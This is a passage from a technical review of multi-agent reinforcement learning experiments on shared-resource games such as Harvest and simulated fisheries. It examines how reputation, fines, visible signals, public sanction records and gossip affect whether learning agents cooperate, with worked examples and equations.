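With reputation, the agents ended up collecting more than 110 apples each per episode, compared with about 50 without it. They also aimed their punishments better. Wu and Silva measured how often the beam hit an agent with a negative reputation, and this share was higher in every group with reputation than in the group without it. It was highest when agents shared their opinions with the whole population.

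The added reward was large. Agents received their reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1, as a reward at every step, while an apple was worth 1. An agent that kept its reputation 0.2 higher for 1,000 steps would gain 200, more than it was likely to earn from apples. It therefore had a strong reason to leave the last apples alone, even if nobody ever tagged it. Dougherty and colleagues had deliberately left out this kind of incentive. But the two experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show that the added reward caused the different results.

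Agents can learn to use reputation from the game's rewards alone, as those built by Song and colleagues did. Their agents played in groups of ten and met in pairs. In one version of the donation game, an agent could give up 0.3 in reward so that its partner gained 0.5. The agents learned to cooperate in this version, whereas ordinary PPO agents ended up refusing to help one another even in an easier one.

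Song and colleagues gave their agents components for forming and using opinions of others, which the 2021 agents did not have. Their game also made punishment easier. An agent that refuses to help a partner with a bad reputation saves 0.3, while an agent in Harvest gives up harvesting time to fire the beam. When Song and colleagues moved their agents to a small grid world where they competed for coins, cooperation improved only moderately.

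## When must agents observe a mechanism for it to work?

Agents do not have to observe a mechanism that penalizes the same act equally every time, because they can learn from their rewards alone that the act now brings less reward. But many mechanisms depend on circumstances, such as how many apples are left or whether a nearby agent has been overharvesting. Agents then have to observe those circumstances, or remember enough to work them out. If they can't, they learn a single response based on the average of all the cases.

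### A fine that applies half the time

Suppose an agent earns 1 for eating an apple. A designer adds a fine of 1.6 for eating one when the stock is low, which is half the time. For simplicity, we ignore the effect of eating on the later stock.

An agent that can tell when the fine applies eats only when the stock is high. It earns 1 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, or 0.5 on average. An agent that can't tell has to treat all rounds alike. If it always eats, it earns

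$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 1.6) = 0.2$$

per round. Never eating earns 0, so it always eats. Eating at random in a share $p$ of the rounds earns only $0.2p$, so that doesn't help either. The fine takes an average of 0.8 per round from this agent and leaves its behaviour exactly as it was.

If the designer raises the fine to 2.4, the agent that can tell whether apples are scarce behaves as before and still earns 0.5. The other agent would now earn $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 2.4) = -0.2$ on average by eating, so it never eats. This protects the apples when they are scarce but wastes them when they are plentiful.

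In general, if the stock is low in a share $q$ of the rounds and a fine $F$ applies only in those rounds, the fine deters an agent that can tell when the stock is low if $F > 1$, but deters an agent that can't tell only if $F > 1/q$. If the stock is low in one round out of ten, the fine must exceed 10 to deter an agent that can't tell, and it then also stops that agent from eating in the nine rounds when eating does no harm.

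### Why the agent cannot treat the two cases differently

Let $h$ be the input to an agent's policy, which is its current observation and perhaps what it remembers of earlier ones. If two states of the simulation produce the same $h$, the policy gives the same probabilities in both, however long the agent trains. What it learns about an action $a$ is an average:

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, Q(s, a)$$

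Here $Q(s, a)$ is the reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s \mid h)$ is how often the state is really $s$ when the input is $h$.

Those frequencies depend on how the agents themselves behave during training. If greedy agents keep the stock low 80% of the time, eating under the fine of 1.6 earns $1 - 0.8 \times 1.6 = -0.28$ on average, and an agent that can't see the stock learns to stop eating. If enough agents stop, the stock recovers and the average reward for eating becomes positive again. The same fine can therefore seem useless or effective depending on the state of the commons during training.

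Memory can partly replace observation. Suppose the stock has a 90% chance of staying as it is from one round to the next. An agent that remembers being fined last round can expect to earn $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-0.6) = -0.44$ by eating again, so it should wait. The memory becomes less useful with time. By the seventh round after the fine, the chance that the stock is low has fallen to about 60%, and the expected reward from eating is positive again. Eating sooner may still be worthwhile, because it also reveals whether the fine still applies.

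This only works if the agent can remember its rewards. A reward always affects what an agent learns, but many designs leave it out of the input the agent uses to choose its next action. The survey *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when agents see only part of the state, the best policy may depend on past observations and actions. Designers therefore often use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

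### What can work unseen

A constant charge on an agent's own act works without the agent observing it. In the lake example, the charge of 1.6 makes catching the eleventh fish a loss in every round, so the agent does not need to distinguish between rounds.

When a rule depends on who did what, however, agents can learn it from their rewards only if they can see which agents it applies to. Suppose agents gain 10 for tagging an overharvester and lose 10 for tagging anyone else. If half of the agents they meet are overharvesters and they can't tell which, tagging earns nothing on average. A reputation score that carries no reward of its own has no effect unless agents can see it.

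Agents don't necessarily need every fact behind a rule. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) studied a single learner controlled by an authority that can see things the learner can't. In their example, a robot must serve each party guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The robot doesn't know the guests' ages or what they have already received. They proved that, under certain conditions, the robot can still learn the best policy if the authority gives it rewards for following the rule and a signal showing which stage of the rule it has reached. Without the signal, the robot could not act differently at different stages.

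They also tested this in Breakout, a video game in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The agent saw the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, but not which bricks remained. With the rewards and the stage signal, it learned to clear the columns from left to right.

Suppose an agent fishing the lake gets no penalty for its first excess catch but is excluded after its second. The agent needs to know how many excess catches it has made, but it doesn't need the full record of catches. Likewise, a lamp that lights up when a fine applies can replace a reading of the stock. However, the proof relies on the hidden facts adding nothing to the agent's predictions once it knows the stage and its own observations, which often isn't true in a commons. For example, the lamp may not show whether the stock is about to recover, which might affect how long an agent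 should wait.

### What a designer may have to show

| Information | When agents need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The stock | The best harvest, or the charge on it, depends on how much is left | The number of fish in the lake |
| The rule now in force | The rule changes during play or between episodes | A lamp that shows when a fine applies, or the terms of a contract the agents have signed |
| The agent's own standing | The cost of the next offence depends on earlier ones | The number of strikes against it |
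| Others' identity and standing | Agents should treat offenders differently | A colour that shows each agent's recent conduct |
| Past sanctions | Agents have to work out what the group punishes, or whether anyone enforces a rule | A record of who punished whom, and for what |

Even agents that face no mechanism may need to see the stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites laboratory studies in which uncertainty about the level of a shared resource led people to take more of it.

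Simulations differ in how much agents can learn about past sanctions. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer has to infer a group's unstated norm from how others behave. When the group sanctions an agent, everyone sees a red X on it for one step. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations, including a fishery, in which agents built from language models can report one another. The only lasting sign of a sanction is a list of banned agents. Agents don't learn who reported whom or which reports the system upheld, so an agent that sees a new name on the list has to guess what the offence was.

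### Why agents may not use what they see

An agent can observe a signal and still struggle to learn from it, possibly because of the signal's scale. In the simplest neural-network training, each step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A weight that multiplies a score of 0.01 therefore changes a hundred times more slowly than one that multiplies a 1 marking an apple. With a score of 50, a single step can change the network's output drastically. Modern training methods correct some of this, but rescaling scores to a range such as −1 to 1 is safer.

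The signal may also take up very little of the input. An agent in the original Harvest game sees more than 400 squares. If a separate image layer holds reputation scores, as in the 2021 project, then with two other agents in view, all but two of the numbers in that layer are zero. If a neutral score is zero, a neutral agent looks the same as an empty square in that layer. The network has to learn to combine this layer with the one that shows where agents are, and it has few examples to learn from when agents rarely meet. A designer could instead colour the agents by reputation, or supply an agent's own standing as a separate number outside the image.

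An agent without memory can respond to a signal only while it is visible. The red X that marks an offender in *NormGym* lasts one step, so on the next step such an agent would treat the offender like anyone else. A mark that lasted until the offender's next good act would avoid this problem.

Finally, agents can't learn what a signal means if it never varies during training. If the lamp in the earlier example is always on, the agent never learns what to do when it goes off. Overuse can have the same effect, since agents that always strip the map early rarely see a healthy stock later in an episode. *Kant-Q* (2026) avoids this in a fishery where learners can see the stock. Each episode starts with a random number of fish, so the learners visit every stock level.

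### A clock that helped agents take turns

An experiment that isolates the effect of observation has to change what agents see and keep their rewards, actions and learning method the same. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) came close to this in a simulated fishery with 2 to 64 agents. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1, and learned with PPO. Its input was its last effort, its last reward and a signal that all the agents shared.

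The signal was a number that repeated in a cycle, like the days of the week. It carried no information about the fish and had no effect on rewards. In the control runs, the signal had only one value, so it gave the agents no information. Danassis and colleagues ran each setting eight times and called a result sustainable if the fish lasted the full 500 steps.

With the cycling signal, the agents could fish sustainably in a range of conditions that was 46% wider on average. The signal raised their total earnings by an average of 258%, and by 3,306% in the best case. These percentages are so large partly because agents without the signal sometimes wiped out the fish early and earned very little. The benefit was greatest when fish were scarce and fell below 10% when they were abundant.

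The signal worked by letting agents coordinate. Suppose two agents want exactly one of them to fish at each step. If each flips its own coin, they succeed only half the time. They could always succeed if one gave up fishing altogether, but that would be unfair. With a shared clock, one can fish on odd steps and the other on even steps. In one run with four agents, two learned to fish on the first and third values of the signal, and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports never having seen agents learn to take turns on their own in its games, so it is striking that a shared signal was enough here.

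When two agents had a signal with three values, they also learned to take turns fishing on the first two and to both rest on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. The number of values didn't have to equal the number of agents. With 32 agents, a signal that cycled through 16 values raised earnings by 263% on average, and one that cycled through 48 raised them by 474%.

Danassis and colleagues checked whether agents were using the signal by measuring how much information it gave about their actions. This measure is zero if an agent acts the same whatever the signal. Among groups that fished sustainably, the measure was highest when fish were scarce, which is also when the signal helped most.

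Danassis and colleagues describe the stock as hidden, but their agents could infer a good deal about it. In normal conditions, an agent that fishes with effort $e$ catches

$$\text{catch} = \frac{e\,s}{2S},$$

where $s$ is the stock and $S$ is the level at which it settles when nobody fishes. The agent's reward equalled its catch, and its input included both the reward and the effort. If it caught 0.2 with an effort of 0.5, the stock must have been at 80% of $S$. The agent still didn't know how much the others had taken in that step. The experiment is therefore good evidence about coordination, but it doesn't test what happens to agents that have no information about the stock. The signal also depended on a learning method that could make use of it. When Danassis and colleagues tried another algorithm, DDPG, the agents found no sustainable policy in any setting, with or without the signal.

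### Signals that may help only during learning

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) also changed only the inputs. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. All the agents shared one neural network, whose basic input was an agent's own last action and its neighbours' last actions.

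In this basic version, cooperation fell as the agents acted more randomly during training. Weng and Lee then added two numbers to the input, one for the current level of randomness and one for how far training had progressed. They averaged 30 runs for each setting. With both numbers, cooperation stayed steady and even rose slightly as randomness increased. The randomness number alone helped a little at low levels of randomness but left cooperation below the basic version at high levels. The progress number alone helped a lot, but only over a narrow range.

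Weng and Lee measured cooperation after training had ended, with randomness fixed at a low level. By then the agents can hardly have got any new information from the two numbers. The numbers probably helped earlier, by letting the network separate what it learned in the chaotic early stages from what still applied later. If so, an observation can be useful in training even if it no longer changes during testing. But the experiment has no shared resource, and its agents share one network rather than learning independently, so the result may not carry over to a game like Harvest.

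### Displaying the rule

In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues compared a rule hidden from agents with the same rule made visible to them. They trained 16 agents with PPO in a version of Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster when more of them share one colour, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Planting earned nothing directly, so each agent had an incentive to eat and leave the planting to others.

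An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted, and could turn grey if it ate without planting. The rule was to plant red berries. An agent gained 10 for zapping a rule-breaker and lost 10 for zapping a red agent, and the target lost 10 either way. In one condition, agents could learn the rule only from their rewards. In another, a three-by-three "altar" in the middle of the map displayed a red berry, and agents that stepped on it kept the image in a memory slot. In a third, there was no rule, and the target of a zap still lost 10, but the zapper gained nothing.

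Groups with the altar earned the most from berries, after subtracting penalties for being zapped, followed by those with the hidden rule and then those with no rule. Under both versions of the rule, more than 95% of the berries were the same colour by halfway through an episode. The main difference was that agents with the altar zapped rule-breakers increasingly often as training went on, whereas agents with the hidden rule gradually stopped zapping, and more of them ate without planting.

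The success of the hidden rule fits the fine example, because the rule never changed and agents could see one another's colours, so rewards were enough to teach it. It is harder to explain why the altar helped further, since it always displayed red and so gave agents no varying information. The memory slot may have helped, because it changed from empty to full when an agent visited the altar. Trivedi and colleagues could have changed the approved colour between episodes to test more directly the value of seeing the rule. Agents without the altar would then have had to work out the rule again each episode.

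### A public record of sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* describes agents that started with no rule to follow and had to learn what their group punished. The researchers also used Allelopathic Harvest and a version of Clean Up in which apples grow only if agents concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, agents have to agree on which work to do and keep doing it, even though each would rather eat. Neither game is about exhausting a resource.

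All the agents received a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent was close enough to zap another, the record showed what it saw at that moment and whether it fired. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image and estimates the probability that a member of the group would punish. For $M$ recorded opportunities, the classifier learned by reducing the loss

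$$L = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{(c,z)} \left[ z \log \Psi(c) + (1 - z) \log\left(1 - \Psi(c)\right) \right]$$

where $c$ is the image, $z$ is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't, and $\Psi(c)$ is the estimated probability. If the agent fired, an estimate of 0.8 adds a loss of 0.22, while an estimate of 0.2 adds 1.61. In practice, the researchers averaged the shots and the missed opportunities separately, so that a classifier could not do well just by predicting that nobody ever fires.

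The classifier's prediction then became an extra input to the agent's policy and also determined a bonus. An agent that zapped another received $+\alpha$ if the classifier put the probability of punishment at 0.5 or more, and $-\beta$ otherwise. Not zapping earned no bonus. In the cleaning game, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 2, compared with 1 for eating an apple. The bonus gave agents a reason to punish offenders themselves instead of leaving it to others.

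Agents also changed colour according to their latest work, so one image was enough to identify an agent that had been eating without contributing. In the berry game, this unexpectedly led to needless planting. Once nearly all the berries were the same colour, agents had little left to plant and risked turning grey, as free-riders did, so they learned to recolour berries rapidly just to look as if they were contributing. The researchers fixed this by making agents turn grey less often as one colour came to dominate.

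Groups with the classifier earned more than groups of ordinary learners in both games, over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. Results varied widely because the classifier reinforced whatever the group happened to punish early on. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observation, because the ordinary learners could also see the colours but lacked the public record, the classifier's verdict and the bonus. A further test changed fewer things at once. In ten runs of the cleaning game, each classifier learned only from sanctions that its own agent had seen. These groups did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with the public record, so sharing the record seems to help, though agents can get some of the benefit without it. No test gave agents the record without the bonus, so the tests don't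 show whether the information alone would have been enough.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier partway through. When they kept training it in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest two reasons. Agents may have kept zapping cooperators by chance, which trained the classifier to label this zapping as approved. Or the punishment may have worked so well that the offence disappeared. Without new examples, the classifier would then have lost its ability to recognize what the group disapproved of, and the offence would have returned. The second explanation would be another case of agents losing a useful response because their experience no longer varied.

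### Four valves on one water tank

In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) varied what agents told one another. Four agents each controlled a valve on a shared water tank and earned rewards for the water they supplied. The tank started with 0.5 units and refilled at a constant rate, while each open valve took 0.025 units per step. The episode ended if the tank ran dry. Every agent could see the water level and how much water it had taken so far.

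With all four valves open, the agents took 0.1 units per step. At the slowest refill rate, 0.03, they had to keep their valves closed about 70% of the time to stop the tank from running dry over a long episode. Pretorius and colleagues compared seven learning systems. In one, the agents were fully independent. In three, neighbours shared information such as observations or policies, and in the other three, agents could learn to send messages. In the main experiments, each agent's reward also included a tenth of its neighbours' rewards.

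The independent agents and two of the three groups that shared information without messages showed much less restraint at the slowest refill rate than at a slightly faster one. They could all see the water running out but had trouble learning to close their valves. When Pretorius and colleagues removed the neighbours' rewards altogether, most of the systems without messages showed very little restraint at any refill rate.

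Pretorius and colleagues also mixed restrained and greedy agents to see which earned more. In the main experiments, NeurComm, one of the messaging systems, was the only system in which agents never gained by being greedy. This is weak evidence for the value of information, because the systems also differed in their network design and training. In the messaging systems, for example, training also adjusts the sender's network to make its messages useful to the receiver, so the agents get more than an extra observation. Some of the payoff estimates also came from very little data. The experiment shows more clearly that agents can read the water level at every step and still have an incentive to take too much, as was often the case in the other systems.

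## Why do agents ignore a reputation score they can see?

Agents can ignore a reputation score they can see, just as the agents on the shared water tank took too much even though they could read its level. In the 2021 experiment with Harvest, agents could see which of their neighbours had been greedy, yet the harvest hardly changed. Ignoring a score can be the right choice, because a good reputation helps an agent only if others treat that agent better because of it. Even when they do, the reward comes late and from strangers, so the agent may never learn which of its actions led to it.

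### How a good name can pay

Game theorists call cooperation through reputation "indirect reciprocity". One agent helps another, and agents that learn of this help the first one later. The usual test is the donation game, in which an agent can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a larger benefit $b$. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 5, two agents that help each other each earn 4. But an agent earns 1 more in that round by refusing to help, whatever its partner does.

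In these models, a social norm is the rule that turns an agent's act into its new reputation. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, set out several well-known norms that use only two labels, good and bad:

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
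| Refused a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a habitual cheat gets a bad reputation, so agents have a reason to keep helping cheats. Stern judging removes that reason, because an agent that helps those with good reputations and refuses those with bad ones always has a good reputation itself, apart from errors.

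### Why everyone can still defect

Suppose that a central program applies stern judging, and that a share $x$ of the other agents are reciprocators, which help good partners and refuse bad ones. The rest never help anybody. An agent now meets a partner with a good label. Helping costs 1, but the agent then goes into its next meeting with a good label instead of a bad one. That matters only if its next partner is a reciprocator, in which case the label is worth 5. So helping pays when $5x > 1$, or in general when

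$$x > \frac{c}{b}.$$

When the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping is 5, a good label is worth earning only if more than a fifth of the other agents act on labels. If none of them do, an agent that helps loses 1 unit of payoff and gains nothing. Its best response is to refuse everyone, so it is an equilibrium for all agents to refuse, however good the norm is.

Agents also can't learn anything useful from the labels when nobody helps. Under stern judging, an agent earns a good label for refusing a bad partner and a bad label for refusing a good one. If every agent always refuses, about half have a good label at any moment, and each label depends only on whom the agent last refused.

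Without reputation, refusing to cooperate is best whatever the others do, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With reputation and a good norm, the best choice depends on what the others do, so the agents face a coordination problem rather than a conflict of interest. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a hare if they doubt the others will cooperate.

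The agents also have to agree on what the labels mean, because a learner sees them only as 0 and 1. If every agent helps partners labelled "bad" and refuses partners labelled "good", stern judging gives everyone a bad label and everyone gets help. This convention works as well as the usual one, but a group split between the two will often refuse help to its own cooperators.

### Ten learners and two labels

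Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether learning agents could find the good equilibrium. They put ten Q-learners in a population where a central program applied stern judging, with one labelling error in a thousand. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents saw each other's labels, and each chose whether to help. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and measured cooperation over the second half of training.

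At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, learning agents under stern judging did hardly better than those under a useless norm. Evolutionary models of ten agents with the same norm and ratio predict 70 to 75% cooperation. The learning agents sustained real cooperation only at a ratio of 10, and the rate was still only about 40%.

In an evolutionary model, agents copy complete strategies from others that are doing well, so they adopt a rule such as "help the good, refuse the bad" whole. Analyses like that of Smit and Santos also let reputations settle before testing a newcomer against the population. A Q-learner, by contrast, has to build the rule one act at a time while nine other agents are also changing. Early in training, the others act more or less at random and hardly respond to labels, so the learner finds that helping lowers its payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. Once all ten agents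 have learned this and stopped helping, an agent that helps does get nothing back.

Anastassacos and colleagues found two ways to get the learners to cooperate. The simpler one was to replace some of them with fixed reciprocators. With training extended to 50,000 episodes and the ratio still at 5, cooperation rose sharply when reciprocators made up about 20% of the population. The same share was enough in populations of other sizes. This closely matches the threshold $c/b$. In a population of ten, a learner meets a reciprocator in 11% of its encounters if there is only one, which is below the threshold, and in 22% if there are two. The learners came to use the same rule as the reciprocators and stopped reading the labels in reverse.

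The other remedy, which Anastassacos and colleagues call introspection, based part of an agent's reward on the payoff it would have earned against a copy of itself. (Their formula and their text put pure self-play at opposite ends of the weighting scale, so the weights they report are ambiguous.) An agent earns 4 against its copy if it helps and 0 if it refuses. If self-play makes up a fraction $w$ of the reward, helping earns more than refusing when $4w > 1 - w$, which again means $w$ must be more than a fifth. This holds even if no agent looks at the labels.

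With the bonus alone, cooperation reached 75% at most. The agents used the labels almost 90% of the time, but they sometimes disagreed about which label deserved help. Adding enough fixed reciprocators to make up 5% of the population raised cooperation to at least 90%. Once the bonus had made agents willing to help, a few reciprocators were apparently enough to get them to agree on what the labels meant.

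In a harder version, a randomly chosen agent, rather than a central program, judged the two agents after each encounter and earned nothing for judging well. Without any remedy, the agents quickly learned to refuse everyone, which left the judges with nothing informative to report. Even when half the population were fixed reciprocators, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the self-play bonus raised cooperation to 80%. The agents then mostly settled on image scoring, although theorists regard it as the weaker norm. It may be easier to learn because a judge needs to look only at what an agent did.

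### Following an act to its reward

Even in a population full of reciprocators, a learning agent has to discover that helping others increases its own reward. The effect is indirect: helping changes the agent's score, the score changes how strangers later treat it, and their treatment changes its reward. The agent has to work out which earlier act led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

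As the paper describes them, the Q-learners of Anastassacos and colleagues saw their partner's label but not their own. When such an agent helps, its immediate payoff is lower by 1, and the learning rule adds that payoff to the value of the next situation. But the agent's table has the same entry for that situation whether the agent has just earned a good label or a bad one. When the good label later brings a gift, the learning rule credits whatever the agent is doing at that point, so helping gets the credit only if the agent has kept helping. The learners still succeeded with 20% reciprocators, but not seeing their own label probably made the good equilibrium harder to find.

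In Smit and Santos's version of the game, only one of the two agents can give. They programmed each Q-learner to attribute receiving a gift, or failing to receive one, to its own most recent act as a giver, which is the act that set its current label. These agents could learn to cooperate, though less on average than evolutionary analysis suggests. Better credit assignment didn't remove the bad equilibrium, because when the benefit of help was low, the population still needed some cooperators from the start.

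Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, tackle credit assignment more directly. In their game, an agent gives any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the giver. Let $a$ be the gift, $\sigma$ the rating, $s$ the score that summarises an agent's ratings, and $g_k$ the gift that the agent later receives from partner $k$. Along the shortest route, a small increase in the gift changes the agent's total reward $R$ by

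$$\frac{dR}{da} = -c + b \sum_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma} \cdot \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}.$$

The three factors after the sum, read from right to left, are the three links in the chain. For example, suppose that an agent loses 1 for each unit it gives and gains 5 for each unit it receives. Suppose also that each rating equals the amount given, that the score is the average of the last five ratings, and that partners give an amount equal to the agent's score. An agent that gives 0.1 more loses 0.1 now. Its rating rises by 0.1 and its score by 0.02, so each of the next five partners gives 0.02 more, which is worth 0.1 to the agent. The five gains total 0.5, so the agent ends up 0.4 ahead. But an agent that learns only from its rewards has to notice an extra 0.1 in each of five separate gains, any of which might be anything from 0 to 5.

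An agent's act can also affect its reward through longer chains of effects. A partner that gives more also gets a better rating, which affects how others treat that partner, and so on. Lin and colleagues' learner adds up all of these effects. It trains private models of how every other agent gives and rates, using public records of gifts and ratings. It then simulates whole episodes with these models and uses calculus to work out how each of its own acts affects its total reward.

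In the main test, the learner had to decide both how much to give and how to rate others. One of the two other agents never gave anything. The other gave more when both its own score and its partner's were high, so the learner needed to earn a high score and also rate this partner generously. The learner reached 99% of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as their reference for full cooperation. In the same game, several standard algorithms settled on constant policies, giving next to nothing whatever the partner's score. They did well in easier populations where a constant policy is the best response, but struggled to learn to treat partners differently based on their scores.

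Part of the 99% came from meeting the same partners again. When no pair met twice, so that an act could have later effects only through reputation, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. The learner still took others' scores into account when giving, but its ratings of them no longer depended on what they had done.

The more important limit is that the experiment placed a single learner among agents whose policies never changed, some of which already rewarded good scores. If nobody acts on scores, the factor $\partial g_k / \partial s$ is zero and the formula reduces to $-c$. Even a learner that traced every consequence perfectly would then learn only that helping isn't worthwhile. The experiment shows that an agent can find its best response to an established reputation system, but not how ten learners could establish one from nothing.

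### Leaving punishment to others

An agent loses nothing by refusing to help a cheat, but tagging an offender in Harvest takes time away from harvesting, so agents have an incentive to leave the tagging to others (second-order free-riding).

Suppose an agent gives up two apples to tag a greedy agent, and this saves ten apples, which ten agents share equally. The tagger gets one apple back and ends up one behind, while the group gains eight. If another agent does the tagging, the first agent gets its share without giving anything up. Even an agent that never overharvests can free-ride in this way. Agents could punish those who fail to punish, but they would lose something by doing so too, so they would again have a reason to leave it to others.

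In principle, punishing defectors might benefit the punisher by improving its reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested this with groups of five deep Q-learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, agents could give up some reward to punish someone. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's public reputation by 2, twice as much as cooperating did, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some versions, agents could also choose their partners by reputation, so an agent with a high reputation would get to play more often.

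When punishing a defector left the punisher 3 worse off overall, agents didn't learn to punish, and no version of the game reached cooperation. Reputation alone had not made up for the loss. Dasgupta and Musolesi then raised the reward for punishing a defector so that the punisher ended up 2 better off, and every version reached cooperation, even those in which agents couldn't choose their partners. One reason reputation wasn't enough may be that being known as a punisher brought little benefit. Even with the higher reward, agents learned to choose cooperators as partners but did not generally favour punishers. Because the comparison covers only two reward levels, it doesn't show whether reputation could have made up for a smaller loss.

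### Agents that want a good name

Some designers avoid these difficulties by giving agents a direct interest in their own reputation. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) did this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, using the game Clean Up, where apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. The clean river is a public good rather than a commons that agents overharvest, but the temptation is similar because an agent can eat the apples while others clean the river.

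Besides apples, each agent received an internal reward

$$r_{\text{rep}} = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c, 0) - \beta \max(c - \bar{c}, 0),$$

where $c$ here stands for the agent's own recent cleaning and $\bar{c}$ is the group average. The average values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were about 2.7 and 0.18. An agent one point below the average therefore lost 2.7 at every step, and an agent one point above lost 0.18. An apple was worth 1. The measure of cleaning rose by one point for each step an agent spent cleaning and then faded by 3% per step. For an agent far below the average, a single act of cleaning could avoid penalties worth dozens of apples.

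McKee and colleagues compared two conditions. In one, agents received everybody's recent contributions as input. In the other, they received only those of agents within nine squares, to imitate anonymity. Groups that could see everyone's contributions cleaned more and collected more apples. They also took turns at the river, and groups that took turns more often earned more. Groups of human players, 120 people in all, showed the same differences when they could tell one another apart and see contributions, compared with when they couldn't.

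Anonymity weakened the agents' reputation penalty as well as hiding information, so comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of information, even though agents had the reputation motive in both. The penalty depended on the same contribution data as the agents' input. An agent in the orchard that couldn't see the cleaners therefore had a lower average to fall behind.

Many of the same researchers later reinterpreted the data in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They point out that trained agents got far more of their reward from apples than from the reputation term, and conclude that the term mainly nudged agents into discovering cleaning. But the term's small share of the reward is weak evidence for this. Agents that keep up with the average incur almost no penalty, however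 large it would be if they stopped, just as a fine that deters everybody collects no money. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that every agent had to know from the start that cleaning was what counted.

### Gossip in Harvest

The 2026 experiment by Wu and Silva, in which reputation more than doubled the harvest, also gave agents a direct interest in their reputation. Its main subject was gossip. Each agent held an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and updated it whenever it saw one of the following:

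| What the observer sees | Effect on its opinion |
|---|---|
| An agent eats one of the last two apples in view | Falls |
| An agent stands next to such an apple and leaves it | Rises |
| No apples anywhere in view | Falls for every agent in sight |
| An agent fires at another in good or neutral standing | Falls |

Agents then averaged their opinions with those of every agent within a certain distance. If three neighbours rated an agent at 0.35, 0.5 and −0.1, all three would afterwards rate it at 0.25. An agent's reputation was the average opinion of it across the population, smoothed over recent updates. Wu and Silva compared no gossip, gossip within five squares and gossip across the whole map, running each condition ten times.

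In all three versions, the apples lasted longer than they did without reputation, and agents tagged each other less. The wider the gossip spread, the larger and more sustainable the harvest. But gossip across the whole map made the harvest less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone then targeted agents with a bad reputation, who had trouble recovering. Gossip within five squares kept most of the benefit without the loss of equality. These results assume that agents share their opinions truthfully, though a self-interested agent might gain by slandering its rivals.

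The agents saw one another in colours that showed the score, and the score also entered their rewards. The comparison group had neither the colours nor the added reward. No run had only one of the two, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Wider gossip also changes more than the information agents have, because it makes the penalty for bad conduct larger. Without gossip, a single witness can lower an agent's reputation from 0 to only about −0.11, because the other eight of the nine opinions stay neutral. With gossip across the whole map, each new sighting moves everyone's opinion, so the same witness can eventually lower the reputation almost to −1.

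Much of the effect probably came from the reward. Wu and Silva also tested 15 agents in a prisoner's dilemma, seated at random in tables of five. Agents scored 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When one defected and the other cooperated, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. Agents with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds, however far gossip spread, while agents without reputation consistently defected.

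The payoffs alone can explain this. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 plus a reputation of 1, or 3 per round, while one that always defects earns 3 minus 1, or 2. Among defectors, a lone cooperator earns 0 plus 1, and a defector earns 1 plus 0, because agents don't rate one another for mutual defection. The two totals are equal until the cooperator starts giving the defectors bad ratings, and then the cooperator earns more than they do. An agent that couldn't see reputations could still learn to cooperate from these rewards.

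In Harvest, the rule about empty views adds a collective penalty. When the map is bare, every agent's reputation falls, and each agent can lose up to 1 per step, the value of one apple.

### A reward under another name?

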